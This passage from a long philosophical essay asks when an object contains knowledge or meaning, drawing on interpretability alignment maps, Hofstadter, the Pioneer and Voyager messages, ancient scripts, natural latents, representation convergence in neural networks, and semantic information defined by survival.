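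Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether they could find such alignments in practice. In one experiment, language models had to name the recipient in sentences where two people appear and one then gives something to the other. The algorithm checks the order of the names and answers accordingly. With a nonlinear map, the models matched this algorithm almost perfectly even when they were untrained. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could be aligned with them too. In these cases, most of the computation must have come from the map, as it does from the model that turns Flint's camera into a detector of sleepiness. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

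By contrast, linear maps came close to a perfect match only towards the end of training in a model with 410 million parameters, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. This suggests that linear maps find something the model learned in training. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may do part of the task themselves.

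The dilemma in their title is that a linear map may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way, while an unrestricted map can find any algorithm. They see "no principled way" to decide how much accuracy should justify a more complex map.

### Which restrictions are principled

In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some alignment map exists, because people can use the map to control the network exactly. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. In one of their examples, a circuit checks whether the left pair matches and separately works out the final answer in a single step. It never stores whether the right pair matches, but we can calculate this by comparing the two values it does store. Under a map that makes this comparison, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm, although many people would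 say that it works differently.

They want an explanation to predict new cases accurately. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child has learned the three-step algorithm, we should expect the same success with pairs of arrows. Similarly, an alignment map should work on inputs that nobody used to build it. Sutter and colleagues had already found that their nonlinear map no longer matched the algorithm well when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

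The XOR key had the same weakness, since it had to be extended for every new letter. Prediction is a good restriction because it gives us a reason to reject the contrived map without first deciding that it looks contrived. But it is only a partial answer, because maps trained on some sentences did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on which new cases we test. Geiger and colleagues accept that good explanations depend on people's interests, and they expect the best restrictions to differ between kinds of systems and tasks. Once someone has chosen the new cases, however, whether a map works on them does not depend on anyone's choice.

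They also suggest that a map will predict well only if it uses states "native to how the system itself works". This gives some support to using linear maps for neural networks. Nanda points out that networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which are sets of weighted sums, so later layers can easily use anything available in linear form. The restriction to linear maps is then based on how the network uses its own activity, not on convenience for researchers.

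Geiger and colleagues mention exceptions: small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store information in a clearly nonlinear form. They knew of no large language model that stored one of an algorithm's variables this way, but this covers only the networks people have examined. If linear storage is common, a theory of training might explain why. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves the learning process exactly for a simple linear network and extends the account to some nonlinear ones, though deep nonlinear networks remain difficult. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) measures when a linear form exists instead of assuming one.

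Other recent work adds different restrictions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm respond identically to every matching change, this doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A stricter definition gives every variable its own block. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never enlarge the difference between two states. This seems a sensible way to exclude faint traces like those on the rock, which a decoder would have to amplify enormously. However, the paper notes that an alignment need not be unique.

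The most promising of these restrictions is based on how the network's later layers read its earlier ones. This is a physical process that would work the same way if nobody were studying it, so the restriction doesn't depend on the researcher. The artifact has no later layers, so nothing inside it determines which decoder is native to it. Any restriction on its decoders has to come from the readers that might find it.

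## Messages meant for unknown readers

Flint's artifact is special because any intelligent species that found it could decode it. Popper asked for much less, only that some possible visitor from space could decipher the logarithm tables. Flint's condition also suggests restricting the artifact's decoders to those that every intelligent finder would arrive at, but this works only if the finders would all arrive at the same decoder.

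In "The Location of Meaning", a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that at least some messages have meaning in themselves, rather than acquiring it only when a mind or a mechanism works on them.

### Record players and jukeboxes

Hofstadter calls a gramophone record an information-bearer and the record player an information-revealer. Pressing two buttons on a jukebox also produces music, but nobody would say that the song was in the buttons. He gives four reasons for treating the record differently:

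- The music doesn't seem to be hidden inside the record player.
- Each stretch of groove corresponds to a stretch of music, as precisely as one likes.
- The same player gets different music out of other records.
- The record and the player are easy to separate.

The XOR key that turns the rock into a physics textbook does well on the second point because each letter depends on its own eight grains. It fails on the third because applying it to another rock produces gibberish.

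DNA is a harder case. Experiments had shown that changes to an organism's DNA pass to its descendants and changes to its proteins don't, so the DNA seems to contain the instructions for building the organism. But a cell needs a great deal of chemistry to carry them out, and the DNA doesn't specify that chemistry. One could see the molecule as a row of jukebox buttons, which select songs but don't contain them. Or one could think a clever enough finder could work out the missing chemistry from the molecule's structure. Hofstadter thinks a civilisation that found an actual molecule might manage this if it had millions of years, but that one that received only the sequence of bases, as abstract symbols, would have almost no chance. If he is right, how readable an object is depends on its physical form as well as on the sequence one can copy from it.

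### Instructions for reading instructions

Hofstadter distinguishes three layers in a message. The frame message makes an object recognisable as something to decode, the outer message indicates how to decode it, and the inner message is what the sender wanted to convey. Someone who finds a sealed bottle on a beach and sees dry paper inside has already understood the frame message. If they recognise the writing as Japanese, they have understood the outer message. The inner message might be a call for help or a poem.

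The sender can't put the outer message into words. A note in Japanese stating that it is in Japanese helps only people who have already recognised the language, and a separate sheet of instructions would need instructions of its own. This seems to imply that nobody can ever read anything. Hofstadter compares the problem to a Lewis Carroll puzzle in which every rule of reasoning needs a further rule for applying it. He answers that brains are physical objects, which run by the laws of physics without needing instructions, so at some point the marks simply cause a reaction in the reader.

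That stops the regress, but it makes the reader's inborn equipment part of the decoder. The sender can only hope to rely on as little of that equipment as possible. Hofstadter illustrates this with two metal plaques. One has two dots, one above the other, and a finder would learn nothing from it. The other has nine rows, with 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots. A finder who counts them may notice that each number is the sum of the two before it, a guess that holds for all of the last seven rows. After that, a plaque with just 1 and 3 is enough to convey 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18 and so on.

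Even a long message needs pattern if unknown readers are to understand it. Hofstadter imagines two records drifting through space, one of a Bach sonata and one of John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4*, in which 24 performers turn the knobs of twelve radios. Finders might make some sense of the patterns in the Bach. To understand the Cage, they would also need to know a good deal about the history of Western music.

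### Meaning as a predictable effect

Hofstadter concludes that an object has meaning to the extent that it "acts upon intelligence in a predictable way". He supports this with the decipherment of ancient texts. Scholars may need decades and whole libraries to read a script, but he feels that the result is inevitable, and that if one team failed, another would reach the same reading. He compares meaning with mass, which people regard as belonging to an object because, unlike weight, it stays the same from planet to planet. If intelligent beings everywhere would get the same message from a record, the message would belong to the record in a similar sense.

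This makes meaning relative to a reader, though the class of possible readers is very large. Hofstadter recognizes the main problem himself, which is that the claim is circular if "intelligent" just means "gets the same meaning out of symbols as we do". He imagines a meteorite that punctures the Bach record and flies on, and asks how we know that it hasn't responded to some higher meaning. Avoiding the circularity would require an independent description of intelligence, and he admits that nobody had one.

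He also accepts that if jukeboxes were as common in nature as carbon atoms, and "A-5" produced the same song in all of them, the song would be the inherent meaning of "A-5". This is hard to believe, because if a jukebox holds 100 songs, the buttons supply less than 7 bits and the machine supplies the rest, however many such machines there are. Similarly, if every intelligent species already knew physics, a single scratch might remind them of it, but the scratch wouldn't contain a textbook's worth of information.

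The rock causes another problem, because a species that studied it for long enough would presumably arrive at the same physics as everyone else, so its effect on intelligence would also be predictable. But any other stone would have led to the same physics, whereas an artifact with one law altered would mislead readers who trusted it. Hofstadter's criterion could therefore require that readers' conclusions vary with the marks. Under this version, the rock would still carry information about its own history, as it does under Dretske's definition. A false textbook would also still count as meaningful, which is right for content but not for knowledge.

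### The arrow on the plaque

People have sent objects to readers they know nothing about. The Pioneer 10 spacecraft, launched in 1972, carries a gold-anodised aluminium plate, six inches by nine. A caption reproduced in Dawson's *Pioneer F Plaque Location* (2022) describes the intended readers as "scientifically educated inhabitants of some other star system". The designers couldn't assume that these readers would have ears or a voice. According to The Planetary Society's *The Pioneer Plaque*, they relied on the one thing both sides were sure to share, the universe. A drawing of a hydrogen atom changing state provides a unit of length, about 21 centimetres, and a unit of time. A binary 8 beside the figure of a woman gives her height as eight units of length, or 168 centimetres.

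Other parts of the plate depend on human habits. An arrow shows the spacecraft's path from the third planet out of the solar system. The art historian Ernst Gombrich, in his 1972 essay *The Visual Image*, objected that an arrow would mean nothing to beings who had never had anything like bows and arrows. Human readers are too familiar with the convention to notice it. The drawings of the man and woman have the same weakness. Astronomy's *Will the messages we sent to the stars be understood?* points out that their mouths are closed, so a stranger might not recognise them as mouths.

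Gombrich's objection applies to some parts of the plate more than others. Finders who didn't understand the arrow could still read the height if they recognised the hydrogen atom. But the atom could be hard to recognise, because it is drawn as two circles joined by a line, and nothing about hydrogen requires anyone to draw it that way.

The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, carry a version of Hofstadter's record. The cover repeats the hydrogen drawing and adds instructions for playing the disc, including the time for one turn (3.6 seconds), given in units of the hydrogen transition. The disc also contains pictures, the first of which is a plain circle that also appears on the cover. Finders who get an ellipse will know their proportions are wrong. Like the later rows of dots on Hofstadter's plaque, the circle lets readers check a guess without asking the sender.

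### Two scripts from Crete

Ancient scripts are a better test, because people have tried to read them. Clerks in Crete and mainland Greece kept accounts on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B. In the 1940s, the American classicist Alice Kober found sets of words that began alike but had different endings, which suggested an inflected language, although she didn't know how to pronounce any of the signs. Michael Ventris, an English architect, built a grid of signs that seemed to share a consonant or a vowel. He tried reading some words as the names of Cretan towns, and in 1952 found that the language was an early form of Greek. A tablet he hadn't used in his work soon supported this. It had drawings of vessels with three handles, four handles or none, and the words beside them, read with his sound values, described those vessels in Greek.

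Hofstadter's criterion would predict this, but the decipherers were human, knew Greek, and rightly expected lists of goods and place names.

Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can give approximate sounds to much of it. But it remained undeciphered for more than a century after its discovery, because there are fewer texts than in Linear B, most of them are short, and the words don't clearly match any known language. Even so, one word presumably means "total", because on several tablets the number after it is the sum of the numbers above it.

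The clerks who wrote Linear A could read it, so their tablets had definite content for them, even if too little text survives for anyone else to recover it. A text can therefore have content without being readable by any intelligent stranger. Such readability is at most necessary for content that doesn't depend on one particular community, which is the kind Flint wanted the artifact to have.

### A rehearsal with a simulated message

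In May 2023, a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message to Earth for an art project called A Sign in Space. Only the media artist Daniela DePaulis and a small group around her knew how to read it. According to the European Space Agency, three radio observatories received the signal, and an online community of 5,000 people took ten days to extract the message from the raw data. It was an image of white dots on a black background, which they named the Starmap. People then proposed hundreds of interpretations, including braille, Morse code and origami.

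Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli decoded the message on 7 June 2024, more than a year after its transmission. DePaulis's *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* quotes Chaffin as saying that he treated the Starmap as the state of a cellular automaton, a grid that changes step by step under a fixed rule. The rule divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and gives a quarter turn to each block that contains exactly one dot. A header in the message indicated this rule. After 6,625 steps, the dots form diagrams of five amino acids for a single frame. Clusters of 1, 6, 7 and 8 dots represent hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, matching their atomic numbers.

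This reading is very unlikely to be an accident. The rule is short, and specifying the number of steps takes only 13 bits, so nearly all the order in the final picture must come from the Starmap. Chaffin could be confident in the result without hearing from the sender, as with other short decoders for long texts.

The exercise is weaker evidence about aliens, because the designers and the solvers belonged to the same species and had learned the same chemistry. Chaffin himself called the notation for the molecules "universal (hopefully)". Even with this shared background, thousands of people took a year to solve it.

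Finding the amino acids also didn't settle what the message was about, because the rule can be run in either direction. KVIA, a television station in Texas, reported that the message might show five molecules breaking up and scattering through space, or scattered pieces coming together to form them. Nothing in the dots determines which, and an arrow would have helped only readers who understood arrows. The designers declined to confirm any interpretation, and DePaulis doubted that people would ever fully agree on what a real alien message meant.

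### Finding the shape of an unknown signal

The volunteers had to guess that the data formed an image. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) proposes a calculation to replace such guesses. Its main example is the message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. The message's 1,679 bits form a picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23. The senders chose 1,679 because it is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so the bits can be arranged in equal rows in only two ways, apart from a single line.

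A vertical line in a picture 23 pixels wide becomes a mark every 23 bits in the signal. Arranging the signal in rows of 23 lines the marks up again, while most other widths scatter them. The method therefore tries every width, allowing for the loss of up to 1% of the bits, and estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of each resulting picture. It does this by cutting the picture into small blocks and looking up each block in a table of what trillions of short programs produce. The correct width should cause a sudden drop in the estimated complexity.

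The method works for the Arecibo message, and still barely works with 3% of the bits randomized, but it fails with much more noise. Enlarging every pixel into a six-by-six square makes the method far more robust but makes the signal 36 times as long. In a test on 102 photographs, the correct dimensions had the lowest estimated complexity in 80% of cases.

The method recovers the layout of a message. Zenil and colleagues use a narrow definition of "meaning", in which a signal has meaning when the receiver has arranged it in the dimensions the sender intended. They accept that the human figure in the Arecibo picture depends on human drawing conventions. Someone who has the picture's correct width still has to work out what the figure is. The method would also find a sharp drop in complexity in a scan of a regular crystal, even though nobody has written anything in it.

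It also requires a sender who isn't trying to deceive, and a compressible message. If the sender has removed all the redundancy, every width gives a picture that looks like noise. *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (2016) suggests that alien messages might be common but compressed, and so hard to recognise. Perfect compression is impossible in general, so the paper looks for traces of order that practical methods leave behind. *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024) recommends that a sender who wants strangers to read a message add redundancy. The most compact statement of the laws of physics would therefore be a poor inscription for the artifact.

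The word "agnostic" in the title also needs qualification, because the theorems behind the method apply in the limit, with unlimited computing. For any one finite signal, the choice of universal computer can still matter.

### Concepts that two minds must share

Finders who have recovered the inscription's layout and grammar still need the concepts it uses. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, one mind's concept must be expressible in another's terms, however different the two minds are.

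They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the observations using a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model uses but nobody observes directly. The temperature of a gas is an example, with X₁ and X₂ as the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

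- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. That is, P(*x*₁, *x*₂|Λ) = P(*x*₁|Λ) P(*x*₂|Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to determine Λ. That is, H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

Temperature approximately meets both. Measuring either portion gives the temperature very precisely, and once we know it, learning the exact motions in one portion gives us almost no information about those in the other.

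Now suppose that Alice's variable Λ_A is natural, and that Bob's variable Λ_B may be anything that satisfies mediation. Then Λ_B determines Λ_A. The argument is short when the conditions hold exactly:

1. By redundancy, Λ_A can be calculated from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ_B, so the two calculated values are independent as well.
3. But the two values are always equal. Two quantities can be both equal and independent only if they don't vary. So once we know Λ_B, Λ_A has only one possible value.

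Even if Bob describes gases in a strange and complicated way, anyone who knew the state of his variable could work out the temperature. Only natural latents are guaranteed to be recoverable in this way. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is therefore certain to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

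If the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem's conclusion also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and finds the median result, then repeats this with the same coin. The two medians nearly always agree, and the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

This is a partial substitute for Lewis's ranking of natural properties. It gives a reason why temperature is a better concept than a contrived grouping of molecular states, regardless of which words anyone learned first. It might also apply to laws. If Alice and Bob are uncertain about a constant of nature, and two separate laboratories can each measure it accurately, the constant is approximately a natural latent between the two sets of results.

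The conditions are demanding, though. Both agents must make the same predictions about the same two observables and agree on how to divide the world into those two. A species with other senses might not meet these conditions. Often, no natural latent exists. For example, there is no exact natural latent between an object's position and the memory cell that is right about it three times in four. Either reading can occur with either position, so only a constant could be calculated from each of them alone. But a constant doesn't satisfy mediation, because the cell and the position are correlated. The theorem is also about concepts rather than marks, and Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who share a natural latent still have to work out which words refer to it.

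### Networks that learn alike

We can't compare human concepts with alien ones, but we can compare separately trained neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. The paper compares pictures and sentences to shadows of the same world.

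Huh and colleagues tested this by giving images from Wikipedia to a vision network and their captions to a language network. For each image, they listed the other images that the vision network placed nearest to it, did the same for its caption in the language network, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours in each list, between one and two matched on average, whereas by chance only about one in a hundred would. They leave open whether this agreement is strong or weak.

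Later work disputes what converges. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common, because wider layers raise chance scores on some measures and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions and used the resulting scores as a baseline. The correlation with the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that networks come to agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances.

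*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues in response that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links the trees shared simply joined an item to its nearest neighbour. They also found that the correction Gröger and colleagues used can itself remove a trend, and they consider global convergence an open question. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reported that the overlap of neighbours collapses on larger sets of images. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the ten nearest neighbours being closer in a larger set, which means the test measures finer distinctions.

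Agreement also seems to depend on the stage of processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found a similarity of 0.875 before they had settled on an answer, but only 0.274 afterwards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even if two networks arrange their inputs in the same way, this doesn't establish what either arrangement is about, so convergence can't replace a theory of content.

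### From networks to aliens

Even if the convergence is real, we can infer little from it about an alien finder, because the networks are not independent. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, choosing subjects that interested them. Many of the language models learned from overlapping collections of text. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to training data and objectives. If two students with the same textbook give the same answers, that is only weak evidence that a student from elsewhere would agree.

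Engineers also build networks to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like humans, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. Both could make representations converge on human-like ones even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues expect agreement only among systems that are good at many tasks, and only as far as their inputs contain the same information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. In their tests, more detailed captions made the representations of language and vision models more similar, which fits this limit.

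A more relevant experiment would compare systems that were trained on data no human had selected, had senses humans lack, and were built for purposes humans don't share. The best argument for Flint's choice of inscription is that such systems might be most likely to agree about physics, since every species that builds a radio telescope has to deal with the same electromagnetism.

Even complete agreement about the world wouldn't produce agreement about how to write it down. Greek and Minoan clerks presumably had much the same concept of a jar, but that hasn't made Linear A readable. The artifact's makers could include redundancy, checks and drawings of things that every finder has seen. They could test the result on every species they knew, but not on the species they had never met, which "any intelligent species" would also include.

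## Usefulness for action and survival

Finders who could read the artifact could use it to build a radio or skip a century of experiments, while an ordinary rock would give them no such help. This usefulness may be what distinguishes the artifact from the rock. On this view, knowledge is whatever makes goal-directed action succeed. Flint first used this idea informally as the standard for judging other definitions, then tried to make it exact.

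### Betting on one state of the world

One of Flint's examples is a computer that has to send a message to a satellite at an unknown position. It has only enough power to transmit once, so it first scans the sky and combines many noisy radio observations into an estimate of the position. Suppose that at the start it has a 90% chance of eventually succeeding, wherever the satellite is. Just before it transmits, its estimate has narrowed to one position. If the satellite is there, success is nearly certain, but if someone moved the satellite at that moment, the message would miss.

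Learning has therefore made the computer's success depend more on how the world is, although people usually think knowledge makes them more flexible. When someone from a community without technology learns to use a search engine, their success also comes to depend more on how the world is. This skill helps them find food, housing and health care, but it would harm them in a world where search engines gave wrong answers, and there are far more ways for the answers to be wrong than right.

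Flint proposed to measure this dependence by "kidnapping" a system. Let P(*e* → *e*′) be how well it performs in environment *e*′ if it was in *e* until someone suddenly moved it. Its knowledge of *e* is then the average, over many similar environments *e*′, of

P(*e*′ → *e*′) − P(*e* → *e*′)

or how much worse it does than if it had been in *e*′ from the start.

One test of knowledge measures how much worse a go-kart takes a turn if we swap a right turn for a left one just as the kart enters it. A kart whose computer uses a camera to plan each turn has already partly committed to turning right, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. A simpler kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course does equally well with or without the swap, so it scores zero. A third kart drives like the simple one but stores everything its sensors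 detect. It has more mutual information with the course than the planning kart, but it also scores zero because the recordings don't affect its driving. The test therefore classifies recorders correctly, which mutual information failed to do when Flint tried it.

But things other than knowledge can also produce a positive score. A kart that has worn out its tyres on gravel will do worse on tarmac than if it had started there, but worn tyres aren't knowledge of gravel. A kart that has mistakenly planned for a left turn is as committed as one that has planned correctly, so we would also have to require that the system does well where it actually is.

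The laws of physics are a problem here, as they were for mutual information. To detect what people had learned from the artifact, we would have to move them somewhere with different laws, and no such place is physically possible.

### The map that nobody used

Flint rejected the definition because of the map lost at sea. Nobody ever acts on the map, so no test of anyone's performance would detect it. But a visitor who boarded the ship before it sank would have seen an accurate map being drawn.

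One solution is to accept that the lost map isn't knowledge and explain why it seems to be. Charlie Steiner suggested that people class maps as knowledge because they expect maps to have readers. Another commenter argued that the map and the kart with the recorder should be treated alike, since a visitor could also retrieve the recorder and find accurate recordings in it. If that possibility makes the map knowledge, it should make the recordings knowledge too, the only difference being the extra computing needed to get the shape of the track out of them. This seems right, and it means that Flint judged the kart by what it did but the map by what someone could do with it.

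The other way out is to adopt the second standard for both. A third commenter proposed that a parchment holds knowledge about a coastline, accessibly for a navigator, to the extent that the navigator can adjust to the coastline by looking at the parchment and not at the coast. To say this in more physical terms, the commenter gave conditions for a helmsman to be using the knowledge in a map:

- Changing the map would change the steering.
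- With the map, the helmsman reaches some target, such as a certain village by a certain time, from a wider range of circumstances than without it.
- Once the helmsman has the map, seeing the coast as well would add little.
- Without the map, seeing the coast would add a lot.

The last two conditions improve on correlation. They give a physical sense in which the map is *about* the coast, since it can take the coast's place in guiding the ship. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't capture this one-way relation.

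For a map that nobody is using, the commenter suggested asking whether a small change, such as carrying the map aboard, would lead the helmsman to use it. The change has to be small because someone given the million-bit XOR key could use the rock as a physics textbook, and changing the rock's grains would then change what that person did. Giving someone that key is a much larger change than carrying a map aboard, so the proposal needs a measure of how much we have changed the reader. Decoder length is an obvious candidate.

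The commenter also pointed out that a helmsman on the other side of the world has no use for this map, even with a copy on board. The map would become useful only if the helmsman wanted to go somewhere else. We could specify a destination in the definition, but then the same map would hold different amounts of knowledge for different voyages.

Another reader of the same post described a model from economics that doesn't require specifying a goal. In this model, ignorance limits what someone can do. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. If the symbols on a paper depend on which kind of iron the smith has, a smith who can read them can treat the two kinds differently, whatever the smith is trying to make. So if one paper lets the smith make every distinction that another does, it is at least as useful for any goal. But the model can't be used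 to compare a paper about iron with one about charcoal unless we know what the smith wants.

### Information that a system needs to survive

If the definition needs a goal, survival is an attractive one because most other goals require it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the part of a system's correlation with its environment that it needs in order to keep existing. They object that when an outside scientist assigns the goal, the information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. Their definition has five steps:

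1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y. Choose a starting distribution *p*(*x*₀, *y*₀) over their joint states and a later time τ at which to examine the system.
2. Define the system's viability at time τ as its negative entropy, V = −H(X_τ).
3. Scramble the correlations by replacing *p*(*x*₀, *y*₀) with *p*(*x*₀)*p*(*y*₀). The system and the environment each have the same range of starting states as before, but neither predicts the other. Let the same dynamics run until τ.
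4. The value of the information is the actual viability minus the viability after scrambling.
5. Now scramble only part of the correlation, by making the system unable to distinguish certain states of the environment. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information that leaves viability unchanged.

Negative entropy is a plausible measure of viability because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms would leave it alive. If the organism's state is very uncertain, the chance that it is in one of those arrangements must be small. For example, if a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and can function in only 2¹⁰ of them, an entropy of 55 bits limits its chance of functioning to about one half. Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, though. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could lose its identity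 without losing viability.

Suppose that food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that a creature knows which but has time to reach only one side. If it eats, it ends up in one definite state on that side. If it doesn't, it dies and decays into any of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely states. Scrambling sends it to the wrong side half the time:

| Outcome | With its information | After scrambling |
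|---|---|---|
| Fed on the left | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fed on the right | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Dead | 0 | 1/2 |
| Entropy at time τ | 1 bit | 1.5 + ½ × 100 = 51.5 bits |

The creature has 1 bit of semantic information, and the value of that information is 51.5 − 1 = 50.5 bits. Flint asked what gives an agent power over its environment, and in this example it isn't the number of bits the agent has. Kolchinsky and Wolpert make the same point with a hamburger that contains a million joules of energy and is in one of two places. Knowing which place increases the energy obtained by half a million joules on average, while acquiring one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

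Their simulation illustrates the fifth step. Food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle with exact information about the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat from one place away, so it can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle places and doesn't need to tell them apart. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, whose entropy is 1.37 bits. This is the amount of semantic information, and its value in the simulation is 22.1 bits.

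In a second version, the agent moves *away* from where it has recorded the food. It also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value is −13.7 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept negative values as their version of misrepresentation. This seems wrong, because the agent has accurate information about the food and only misuses it. In more ordinary cases, too, a belief's effect on survival may not match its truth. A civilisation might learn nuclear physics from the artifact and destroy itself, and villagers may survive because they avoid a malarial swamp that they wrongly think is haunted.

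### How much a forager needs to know

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the definition to a simulated forager. The forager moves across a flat area at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when its fuel runs out. It can detect food up to 4 units away and collect it from 1 unit away. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and keeps going in that direction. Sowinski and colleagues measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime.

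To scramble the information, they made the forager's aim less accurate. At noise level η, its direction is off by a random angle of up to 180° × η either way, and each detection conveys log₂(1/η) bits about where the food is. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then fell sharply. The threshold follows from geometry. A forager with a collection radius *r* and a detection radius R can't miss as long as its error is small enough for the food to pass within reach, so

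η_c = (1/π) sin⁻¹(*r*/R)

With *r* = 1 and R = 4, the critical noise is about 0.08, which means an error of up to 14.5° and about 3.6 bits per detection. Changing the forager's speed or making it wander at random between meals did not change this threshold. A forager that turned in a completely random direction still found some food by accident. According to the paper's formula, if it started with half a tank of fuel, it lived about as long as 83% of a full tank would last.

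Extra accuracy beyond 3.6 bits has almost no effect, but a slightly inaccurate forager still has to travel slightly further. At 6 bits per detection, food at the edge of its range is effectively about 0.1% further away. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, which in this model takes a perfect sensor and infinitely many bits. The figure of 3.6 bits therefore depends on a judgment that such small losses don't count, which is reasonable but is not part of the definition.

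Later studies have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) models a planet whose plants affect its climate, and finds a plateau of high viability with a sharp drop below it. It doesn't call this a true threshold because the study didn't include the full set of scrambled comparisons. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) review these results along with work on coupled oscillators, where the threshold depends on how the oscillators are connected. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* notes that the definition would also cover artificial cells that aren't alive, as long as something keeps them out of equilibrium.

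*Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a talk by Maurizio Magarini about bacteria that follow chemical gradients to food. The bacteria can survive as well as possible without maximising mutual information. Their viability is more closely related to transfer entropy, which measures how much the environment's present state helps to predict a bacterium's next state when the bacterium's present state is already known.

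### What the scientist still chooses

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the result depends on how the scientist divides the world into system and environment, on the timescale and on the starting distribution. Each can change the verdict:

- **Division.** A honeybee that stings an intruder usually dies. If the bee is the system, its information about the intruder has negative value, but if the colony is the system, the value may be positive.
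- **Timescale.** A bird that has hidden food for the winter loses nothing in the next minute if we scramble its memory of the hiding places. Over a year, it may starve.
- **Starting distribution.** Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that rocks score low because swapping them between fields doesn't make them crumble sooner. But suppose half the stones are lumps of salt in a desert and the other half are granite in a rainforest. If we swap them at random, some of the salt ends up in the rain and dissolves. By the definition above, the stones had one bit of semantic information about the climate.

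A second version of the measure avoids the problem with the salt by scrambling the transfer entropy instead of the starting correlations. Salt that stays in the desert doesn't respond to changes in the weather, so this version assigns it a value of zero.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the division, timescale and distribution objectively, by searching for the ones that maximise the amount or value of semantic information. They think such a search might find the agents in a physical system automatically, which is what Flint wanted. But they leave open which quantity to maximise, and a search based on starting correlations could pick out the salt.

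The scientist also has to choose a measure of viability. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues describe it as emerging from the system's own dynamics. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist sets it from outside, though they hope that someone can eventually derive it from the dynamics. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's description seems more accurate, because although the dynamics determine how long a forager lives, Sowinski and colleagues chose lifetime as the measure. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) similarly concludes that in existing cell models the modeller imposes the limits of survival, and that limits arising from the cell itself still need work.

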